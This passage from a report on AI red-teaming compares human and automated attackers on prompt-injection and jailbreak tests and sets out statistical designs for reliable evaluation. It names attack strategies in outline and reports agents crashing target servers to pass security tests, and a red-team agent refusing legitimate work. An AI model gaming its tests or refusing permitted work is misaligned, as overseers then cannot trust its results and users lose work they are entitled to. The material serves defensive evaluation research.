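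Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of attempts that used automation and 47.6% of those that didn't. An attempt here means all of one user's sessions on one puzzle. It counted as automated if any session was automated, even if the user finally found the secret by hand. The paper says that 5.2% of users automated, but the 347 automated attempts are 5.2% of all attempts, so the figure is probably a share of attempts.

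The study supports the first step of the argument. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the sessions, because they began by labelling those with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. But making more attempts clearly helps. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have a 15% chance of at least one success, and 472 would almost certainly produce at least one. One automated session failed 613 times before it extracted a secret, and a person typing by hand would probably have given up much earlier.

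The size of the advantage is much less certain, because users chose whether to automate. Someone who writes a program for a puzzle is probably more skilled and determined than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Casual visitors therefore mostly ended up in the manual group, which would lower its success rate even if automation had no effect.

Users also chose which puzzles to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes. They think this may exaggerate the benefit of automation on the hardest puzzles. It should understate the benefit in the overall percentages, because the easy puzzles raise the manual success rate. It may also explain why users who succeeded manually took a median of 1.5 minutes, while those who succeeded with automation took 11.6.

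In the paper's results, automation did better on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the whole gap. However, only a handful of people automated some of these puzzles, and those who used automation may still have been better attackers than those who didn't.

The results for mixed methods also suggest that self-selection matters. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their puzzles, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. People probably tried a second method when the first one failed, so the mixed group contained more of the difficult cases. This is more likely than manual work making a program less effective.

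### A three-hour test of Llama Scout

In May 2026 Dreadnode described an AI agent that automates much more of the work (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*). The agent takes instructions in ordinary English, chooses the attack methods, writes the code, runs the attacks and compiles a report. In the paper's case study, one operator used it to test Meta's Llama Scout, a chat model, for harmful and biased output. The agent ran 674 attacks covering 68 goals in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

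The paper reports an attack success rate of about 85%, but its breakdown gives a lower figure. Llama Scout complied fully in 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%), complied partly in 20 and refused in 253. Counting partial compliance as success raises the rate to 62%. The 85% matches the paper's 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks, so at least 152 of these findings must be refusals. Exactly 152 findings have low severity, which suggests that the system records some refusals as low-severity findings.

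The paper also gives success rates of 100%, 100% and 96% for the three attack methods. These can't average 85%, so they must have been counted differently.

All these figures depend on an automated judge, and one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Operators can correct the judge's decisions by hand, but reviewing all 573 findings at two minutes each would take 19 hours, about six times as long as the test itself.

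The study comes from the company that makes the system, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* lists further limits. Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the results are weak evidence about newer and stronger models. A full assessment would take days. Dheekonda and colleagues claim a reduction "from weeks to hours" in the paper's title, but they didn't time human experts on the same job or compare the agent's choice of attacks with the experts' choices.

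The system can also treat some attacks differently from others. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent running the test sometimes refused legitimate work because its underlying model classified the request as harmful. He said the study used Kimi because models with heavy safety training refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. A pipeline built on a model with heavy safety training could skip the same subjects every week. If it didn't record its refusals, the company might take the missing results as a sign that the agent being tested was secure on those subjects.

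### Many successes from a few strategies

A pipeline can also carry out thousands of successful attacks without finding many weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment in which training an agent on more successful injections often left it easier to hijack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the experiment on agents built on small language models. It compared automated attackers with one another and involved no human testers.

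Developers often collect injections that work against an agent and train the agent to resist them. To collect them, He and colleagues used two published attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model that earns a reward during training whenever one of its injections hijacks the agent. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 385 of 560 practice tasks with 7,132 successful injections, and RL-Hammer broke 187 with 4,282. Both averaged about 20 successful injections per task they broke.

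The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each collection, either by rewarding good behaviour or by having the model copy correct actions. They repeated the experiment with Llama-8B. They attacked every trained agent with three new methods on 40 different tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful method broke.

| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
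|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The gap of eight tasks could also be chance, since two independent samples of 40 would differ by that much about once in 15 tries. According to Zorz, the researchers had also picked these 40 tasks because simple attacks broke them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more injections improve a defence, but it doesn't show that they weaken it.

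He and colleagues suggest that the attackers kept reusing a few strategies. An attacker that can hijack an agent by claiming that the user's task is already finished can earn rewards by making the same claim in task after task. Both attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

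To test this explanation, He and colleagues used language models to identify the strategy behind each successful injection and list the distinct ones. A model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising early in training and sometimes fell. A growing collection can't lose strategies, so a falling score shows the measure is imperfect. He and colleagues think frequent strategies may crowd out rare ones when the software builds the list.

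They also trained their own attacker, which earned an extra reward for successes that its existing list of strategies couldn't explain, and its score reached about 0.60. This suggests that a pipeline can search more widely if its designers reward it for doing so, although the reward and the score rely on much the same method.

A large number of successful attacks therefore says little about how many weaknesses a pipeline has found. Suppose the company's pipeline reports 500 successful emails, of which 460 use one strategy and two other strategies account for 20 each. Ecologists have a measure of diversity that suits this problem, the effective number of species. Applied to attacks, it is

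1 / Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the share of successes that use strategy i. Here it equals 1 / (0.92² + 0.04² + 0.04²), or about 1.2, so the 500 emails are hardly more varied than a collection with a single strategy. If Anna has five successes that each use a different strategy, her effective number is 5.

The 460 similar emails are still somewhat useful because they show that the weakness is easy to exploit, and engineers can use them to check that a repair blocks more than one wording. People repeat themselves too, as the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed showed.

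Repetition can also make a pipeline look reliable. If it uses one strategy that works at about the same rate every week, the company may consider the test dependable even though its search is narrow.

### Hundreds of people against one search

The experiment with PISmith and RL-Hammer doesn't show whether people would have found the missing strategies. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested people and a program on some of the same scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. More than 500 people entered its competition to attack agents in AgentDojo with planted text. An automated search attacked 29 of the competition's scenarios and could query the agent up to 800 times in each.

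For each of the 29 scenarios, at least one human tester found a successful attack. The automated search found one for 20 of them (69%).

Nasr and colleagues warn that this comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. If 300 people each had a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, and their results were independent, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. If a company hired two such testers, at least one would succeed about 4% of the time.

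The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individual testers. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

More runs might help the search break the nine scenarios it missed, depending on why it missed them. If each run has a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, two independent runs would break about 90% of the scenarios and five would break over 99%. If every run misses the same nine, 300 runs would still break only 69%. Nasr and colleagues expect more runs to help considerably because the results vary a lot between runs. This is in tension with the argument from consistency, because a second run can find something new only if it differs from the first.

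An appendix to the paper explains why attempts by people and programs are hard to compare:

- **Skill.** Competitors range from beginners to experts, and some submit the same attack again and again, so the average attempt says little about what a good attacker can do.
- **Cost.** A program can make hundreds of attempts while a person writes a few. It may need more attempts but less time.
- **Effort.** People work harder on some scenarios than on others, while the search follows the same procedure each time.

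The competition's results show that success rates per attempt can be misleading. When the organizers added a filter called PromptGuard, a larger share of submissions succeeded on five of the six models. On one of them, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Probably either different people attacked the protected agents, or the same people had already practised on the unprotected ones. The filter itself is unlikely to have made the agents easier to attack. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, so some competitors may have used attempts to shorten an attack that already worked.

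### OpenAI's automated attackers

A newer comparison gives almost the opposite result. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, GPT-Red successfully attacked an agent that used GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%.

| Comparison | People | Automation | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
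| Puzzles on Crucible (Mulla and colleagues) | 47.6% | 69.5% | 8.0 attempts per session against 472.5 |
| 29 agent scenarios, everyone together (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% | 69% | Up to several hundred people against one search |
| 29 agent scenarios, best person to try them all (Nasr and colleagues) | 75% | 69% | Uneven for the person; up to 800 queries per scenario for the search |
| Agent using GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 13% | 84% | Not reported |

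Part of the difference probably comes from the attackers. Nasr and colleagues' search used a general-purpose model that followed written instructions. GPT-Red was trained against many defending models that were learning to resist it at the same time, and its training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind. The test scenarios differed from those in its training, so it hadn't simply memorized answers to them.

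The human figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how many people took part, how many attempts they made, or whether a scenario counted as broken after one person succeeded. GPT-Red's lead is remarkable if 13% is the combined result of hundreds of people, but if it describes a typical person, the company can learn less from it about what a group of experts could find. The result also comes from OpenAI, which developed both the attacker and the target.

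In its 2025 post on the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI says that its automated attacker found attack strategies that had appeared neither in its human testing campaign nor in outside reports. But the attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outside testers can't see. OpenAI also doesn't say whether its human testers found any strategies that the automated attacker missed, and the company would need to know that before replacing the testers.

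It can be hard to establish that a strategy is new. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red found a new class of injections, which imitate a model's own reasoning and succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study also imitated models' reasoning, so people may have had a similar idea independently. Nasr and colleagues looked over the attacks their search produced and noticed no completely new strategy.

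OpenAI later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is a large improvement, but it is little evidence of how the model handles other attacks, as is a good score on a stored suite that a vendor has trained against. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

### Choosing what to attack

The comparisons between people and programs gave both a goal. Crucible's users knew they had to extract a secret, and competitors in AgentDojo knew what they had to make the agent do. The results therefore show how well people and programs reach a known goal, but not how well they choose one.

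The case for human testers is strongest here because some of them know the business, like the tester who has worked in accounts. Once she has shown that the assistant will change a supplier's bank details, an engineer can add that attack to the pipeline, which can test hundreds of variations every week.

People may also do better with unfamiliar kinds of attack. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still outperform his company's agent at combining weaknesses in new ways, at deception that depends heavily on context, and at attacking systems that few people have attacked before. His statement deserves some weight because he has a commercial reason to say the opposite, but it is a judgement, and his company hasn't formally measured the difference.

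*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because the field has no standard definition of a successful test. The paper compares the push to automate red-teaming with the automation of content moderation, and warns that automation may limit opportunities to strengthen the human side. This could eventually weaken the automated pipelines too, because if companies stop employing testers for routine work, fewer people will gain the experience needed to invent new attacks.

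AI testers are improving quickly. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best models solved up to 61% of 70 red-teaming challenges without seeing how the targets worked. GPT-Red came a year later and beat the human testers by a wide margin. These tests differ, so they can't show how fast the gap is closing. Still, a company that last compared its testers with an automated pipeline in 2025 should probably repeat the comparison.

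Even the human advantage in choosing goals may not last. Part of Anna's advantage is that she can learn how the company pays its suppliers, while most pipelines receive only a list of goals. An AI tester with access to the payment procedures might well suggest changing the bank details on its own. Anna would probably find more with those documents too, so a fair comparison would have to give her the same access.

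## Test designs that separate the tester from the agent

Suppose Anna's attacks on the office assistant succeed 30% of the time. The company can't tell from her results alone whether the assistant is weak or Anna is skilled. Another thousand attempts would give a more precise estimate of her success rate, but that rate would still depend on both Anna and the assistant. To separate their effects, the company needs other people to attack the assistant and Anna to attack other agents.

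### Every tester on every agent

Suppose the company is thinking of switching to a rival product and has Anna and Ben attack both products. The table shows two possible sets of success rates.

| | Current assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| First case, Anna | 30% | 20% |
| First case, Ben | 20% | 10% |
| Second case, Anna | 30% | 10% |
| Second case, Ben | 10% | 30% |

In the first case, Anna does ten points better than Ben against both products. Both testers find the rival harder to attack, so the company can see that Anna is the better attacker and still choose the rival. In the second case, the two testers have the same average, and so do the two products. Perhaps Anna is good with planted emails, which the current assistant handles badly, and Ben is good with shared files, which the rival handles badly. Statisticians call it an interaction when a tester's advantage depends on the product.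 Anna's results favor the rival and Ben's favor the current assistant, so if the company had hired only one of them, its choice would have depended on which one.

In a crossed design, every tester attacks every agent. Each tester should make several attempts on each agent, because after a single attempt you can't tell luck from an interaction, where a tester does unusually well or badly against a particular agent. Testers also learn as they go, so in a test of two agents, half the testers should start with one and half with the other. A company with only one agent can compare it with an earlier version or with the same agent without its safeguards.

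In UK AISI's study of 6,390 transcripts, nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times, which crossed models with tasks rather than with testers. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed comes closer to crossing models with testers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, according to NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to. But the competitors chose their own targets, so a model that attracted the best of them could look less secure than it was.

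### How much of the variation comes from the tester

Suppose each attempt is a half-day session, and a reviewer scores it from 0 to 20 for how far the attack got. The score is then a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + agent + tester + (agent × tester) + residual.

The agent part is how far this agent's scores lie from the average across all testers, and the tester part is how far this tester's scores lie from the average across all agents. The interaction is how much better or worse the tester does against this agent than expected from those two parts. The residual covers changes from one attempt to the next, including chance in the agent. A crossed test lets an analyst estimate how widely each part varies, and these estimates are called variance components.

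If the company only wants to rank agents, Anna's general skill doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to the score of every agent she attacks. The interaction and the residual do matter, though averaging reduces both. The reliability coefficient for ranking agents is therefore

V_agent / (V_agent + V_agent×tester / testers + V_residual / total attempts),

where the total counts all testers' attempts on one agent. A coefficient of 0.5 means that half the variation in the agents' average scores comes from real differences between agents, and the other half from the choice of testers and from chance. Psychologists use the same method for exams with several examiners and call it generalizability theory.

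In a hypothetical example, the variance is 4 for agents, 3 for the tester-agent interaction and 6 for the residual. If one tester makes three attempts on each agent, the reliability coefficient is 4 / (4 + 3/1 + 6/3) = 0.44.

| Testers | Attempts by each tester on each agent | Total attempts on each agent | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.53 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.57 |
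| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.76 |

Increasing Anna's attempts from three to twelve raises the coefficient by only 0.09, because the extra attempts shrink the residual term but don't change the interaction. If four people share the twelve attempts, the coefficient rises to 0.76. Even four people making one attempt each produce a higher coefficient than Anna does with twelve.

The company would have to estimate these variances from its own data. An analysis of variance does this with three mean squares, which measure the spread between repeated attempts, the spread due to the interaction and the spread between agents. Suppose four testers each make three attempts on each agent, and the mean squares are 6, 15 and 63. The residual variance is then 6, the interaction variance is (15 − 6) / 3 = 3, and the agent variance is (63 − 15) / 12 = 4. These estimates are rough. With five agents,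 the 95% interval for the interaction variance would run from below 1 to about 12. A first crossed test can therefore show that the choice of tester matters, but it can't measure the effect precisely.

The coefficient also applies only to rankings. If the company wants to know whether an agent stays below a fixed limit, such as 8 points, the testers' general skill matters too, because four strong testers could push every agent over the limit. The denominator then needs another term, V_tester / testers. With a tester variance of 5, the coefficient falls from 0.76 to 0.62 for four testers making three attempts each, and from 0.53 to 0.32 for one tester making twelve.

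A high coefficient also doesn't make a test valid. If no tester thinks of changing a supplier's bank details, they will all overrate agents with this weakness, and the calculation will count their shared mistake as a real difference between agents.

### Pipelines need company too

A pipeline counts as one tester in this calculation. It may be better at attacking some agents than others, and more runs won't change that. With the same variances, a single pipeline could never get past 0.57. To do better, the company has to add pipelines that differ in their attacker model, search method or goals. Changing the seed helps average out the luck of each search, but it doesn't count as adding a pipeline.

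Pipelines also have to differ enough from one another, because four that share an attacker model will tend to do well and badly against the same agents. If the correlation between their interaction effects is 0.5, the interaction term is 3 × (1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 1.9 instead of 0.75. With three attempts per pipeline, the coefficient then falls from 0.76 to 0.63, which is lower than two independent pipelines would give with the same twelve attempts in total.

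### When the result is only success or failure

The sum of parts works well enough for a score from 0 to 20, but badly for single attacks that either succeed or fail. If an agent gives in to 5% of attacks and Ben's success rate is usually ten points below average, the sum predicts that he will succeed −5% of the time. The residual variance also depends on the success rate p. It equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 1%.

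A logistic mixed model avoids both problems by adding up effects on the log odds of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + agent + tester + (agent × tester).

Feffer and colleagues used this kind of model for instructions. It is the right form when each attempt has a yes-or-no result, especially if success is rare or some testers made more attempts than others. The analyst should treat the testers as a sample if the conclusion is meant to hold for other testers. If the company is only choosing between two named products, it can estimate a separate fixed effect for each. The reliability formula doesn't carry over directly, because the variances are on the log-odds scale and the chance variation in each attempt depends on p.

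NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* applies statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task, but these averages don't show how their results varied. On the table-reading task, they were more consistent when they answered the same question again than on the logical-fallacy task, but their results varied more from one question to another.

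NIST also separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly on the wider set. The company faces the same choice with testers, because a difference between two assistants may be well established for Anna, Ben and two colleagues but not for testers in general. NIST's analysis covers questions and repeated trials, so anyone who uses it for red-teaming has to add testers to the model. Defence testing is a precedent, since its trials involve human operators and mixed models are the standard way to analyse grouped data, according to Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*. For AI tests, UK AISI's HiBayES framework fits models of this type to repeated and nested results.

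### A procedure for people and pipelines

A crossed design allows a fair comparison of agents, but it doesn't produce new attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, describes free exploration as useful for producing test items but insufficient for standardized measurement. A company can have testers explore freely first, then use the attacks they find in a crossed design.

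Testing starts with several people who explore the assistant separately, under a broad brief, and don't discuss their findings until they have submitted them. The textbook compares two ways to spend 50 hours of testing. Either 50 people each try a wide range of attacks for one hour, or five experts each spend ten hours on a single kind of attack. The first plan covers more kinds of attack, while the second produces attacks hard enough to tell two strong agents apart. A mix of the two is probably best for a new agent.

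An engineer then turns each finding into a test that a program can replay. For Anna's forwarded invoice, the test needs a saved mailbox, the planted email, the worker's request and a rule for judging success. The company should also add harmless requests, because an assistant that refuses to summarize any mail would otherwise look perfectly secure. Someone also has to check that the tests work. When CAISI prepared AgentDojo for its hijacking tests, its staff spent several days improving the software, including fixing bugs in the standard scenarios.

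Next, pipelines change the wording of the planted email, its place in the inbox and the worker's request, and run each version many times. Attacks that the company has tuned on certain requests will look too strong on those requests, so it should report results only on requests it has held back. CAISI did this, and it also found that attacks developed for one AgentDojo environment worked in the other three. The company should report results separately for each goal, since an average can hide a rare theft of files behind many harmless emails.

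At least two reviewers then score a sample of the runs without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues recommend in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) that human raters also not know what result the researcher expects. Hiding the names of the agent and the tester would help too. The sample has to include runs the judge did not flag. The company can then calculate kappa and correct for the judge's errors.

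After the company adds a new model, tool or permission, it replays the stored tests and brings in people to explore freely again. Some of these testers should be new to the assistant and shouldn't see the old findings until they finish. The company adds whatever the testers find to the suite.

Some evidence supports each step, but that doesn't show that the whole procedure works. A company could check by counting the serious weaknesses that the pipelines missed but later rounds of exploration found.

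### What another team needs to repeat the test

Much of what a second team needs is easy to save during a test and nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

| Subject | What to record |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model version and provider, system prompt, tools, permissions, memory, safeguards switched on or off |
| Environment | Copies of the mailbox, files and web pages as they stood before each run |
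| Testers | Full brief, time, pay, tools, access, experience and knowledge of earlier findings |
| Attacks | Exact text, where it was planted, the user's request and the order of attempts, including failures |
| Pipeline | Code version, attacker model, settings, seeds and stopping rules |
| Scoring | Success criteria, the judge's instructions and output, and each reviewer's marks before any discussion |
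| Results | Every run, the counting rule, service errors and any runs left out |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends many of the same records. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document advises outside evaluators to keep full logs of the model and the judge, and to label each run as a trial, a development run or a final test. Without those labels, a second team might count runs that the first team made while fixing its software. The row on testers is an addition, because the network's advice covers only automated tests.

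### Reading the transcripts

Complete records help only if someone reads them, because a run can be scored wrongly. A false pass is a run counted as resistance even though the agent never encountered the attack, perhaps because the mail tool was down, or gave in to it without anyone noticing. A false failure is a run counted as a successful attack even though the agent did nothing wrong, perhaps because the worker really had asked it to send that invoice.

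Most published examples come from tests of what agents can do, where a pass means the agent completed its task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI searched its old transcripts for agents that had passed without doing what the test was meant to measure. In one set of security tasks, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The scoring program accepted this, so the agents got credit for a skill they hadn't shown. Such solutions appeared in at least 4.8% of the logs, compared with 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating in two public benchmarks.

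The errors can be much larger in the other direction. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, had language models review the transcripts, and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

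Without those tasks, the average score of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, where a score is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts. The agents must therefore have scored under 2% on the faulty half. The new score shows that the old one largely measured the faults. It doesn't show that the agents would have passed those tasks if someone had repaired them, because removing tasks that almost every agent fails is bound to raise the average.

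Kirgis and colleagues also found a security problem that did not show up in the scores. Two models scored roughly the same, but customers talked one of them into breaking the airline's rules about four times as often as the other.

Nobody can read every transcript of a large test. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some at random and some that look suspicious, such as runs that hit a limit, successes that took very few steps, and cases where repeated attempts gave different results. Length alone can be a clue. UK AISI discovered how often one model had refused its security puzzles by investigating a cluster of transcripts about 800 messages long.

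Software can search the rest, but people have to check its results. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a search for words like "sorry" found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then built a language-model scanner with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Such a scanner is another judge, so it needs the same comparison with human labels.

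### What current guidance asks for

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, noted that red-teaming had no industry standards and that inexperienced reviewers may miss or misjudge harmful output. The paper was about models that generate content. Guidance has since become more detailed, mainly for automated tests.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft that NIST published in January 2026. The draft covers language models and agents, but only in automated benchmarks. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The International Network's document leaves out red-teaming and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agents. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, works on red-teaming more directly. Its AI Exchange is a partner in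 the research behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), which assesses an open-source attack tool from Microsoft.

| Source | Repetition | Disclosure | Tester competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Repeat attacks if a real attacker could; separate variation within and between questions | State what the accuracy figure refers to and which assumptions the analysis makes | Benchmark draft addresses technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators |
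| UK AISI, with CAISI and others (Dubois and colleagues) | Rerun scanners and check that results agree | Keep prompts, tool calls, outputs and scores in a searchable database | Several raters for subjective questions; experts for specialized topics |
| International Network | Several trials of each test item, within budget | Keep full logs, settings and versions; report uncertainty | Sets no qualifications for the evaluator |
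| Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP AI Exchange | Replay automated tests after retraining or an update | Log every exchange and its score | Ready-made attacks for less experienced testers; check consistency between testers |

The last cell is the closest this guidance comes to a crossed design. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests giving several testers the same templates and checking whether their coverage matches, and comparing experts' attacks with attacks from templates. A company that did this on two or more agents would have most of the data it needs to estimate the variance components. But PyRIT doesn't itself model an agent's permissions or run its tools, so a company that used it on the office assistant would need its own record of whether the invoice was sent.

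More guidance for agents is coming. MeriTalk reported that CAISI asked industry in January 2026 how it measures the security of agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing tests to suit an organization's aims, and it covers agents. It is still a draft, and the comment period ended on October 6.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

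These designs matter more once outsiders rely on the results. Illinois requires outside audits starting in 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

If one team works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, each agent has its own testers, and nobody can separate the effect of the testers from that of the agent. A critical report might mean that the company's agent is weak or that its evaluators are good. In the invented case with a tester variance of 5, a ranking based on one evaluator per company would have a reliability of 0.32 even after twelve attempts on each agent. A company that can choose its auditor also has a reason to prefer one who finds few problems.

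The two teams could reduce this problem by both testing a third agent, such as one built on an open model. If one team finds twice as many vulnerabilities in it as the other, readers will know to expect more from that team elsewhere. This corrects for general skill but not for a team being better at testing some agents than others, so the teams should also test each other's agents for part of each year, if the companies allow it.

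### Cost, secrecy and narrower exploration

Four testers making three attempts on each agent run as many sessions as one tester making twelve, but the company has to train four people and give them access, and it has to test more than one agent. If it can afford only two testers with three attempts each, the coefficient is still 0.62, higher than a single tester could reach with any number of attempts. Kirgis and colleagues address a similar concern about the cost of reading transcripts, arguing that an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from doing extra runs. That is plausible given what they found in τ-Bench, but they didn't compare the costs. The International Network says it is still an open question which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

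Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a complete record contains working attacks, private mail and details of the vendor's product, and a vendor that sees the stored tests can train against them. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing personal details and giving only independent evaluators access to the full transcripts. The company can still publish its test design, counting rule and counts. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that hides test data from the models it assesses, but it begins with models that handle images and text and doesn't test agent security. Under any such arrangement, the public has to trust whoever holds the records, so more than one outside team should have access.

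The last objection is that a standard design makes testers less curious. Ofcom counts the freedom to change attacks along the way among red-teaming's main advantages, and the International Network warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. A crossed test does limit testers, because they must pursue the same goals on every agent. The company can protect exploration by giving it separate time and leaving those findings out of the comparison. If money is short, a company choosing between two assistants needs the crossed test more than exploration, while one about to release a new assistant should probably spend most of its budget on exploration.
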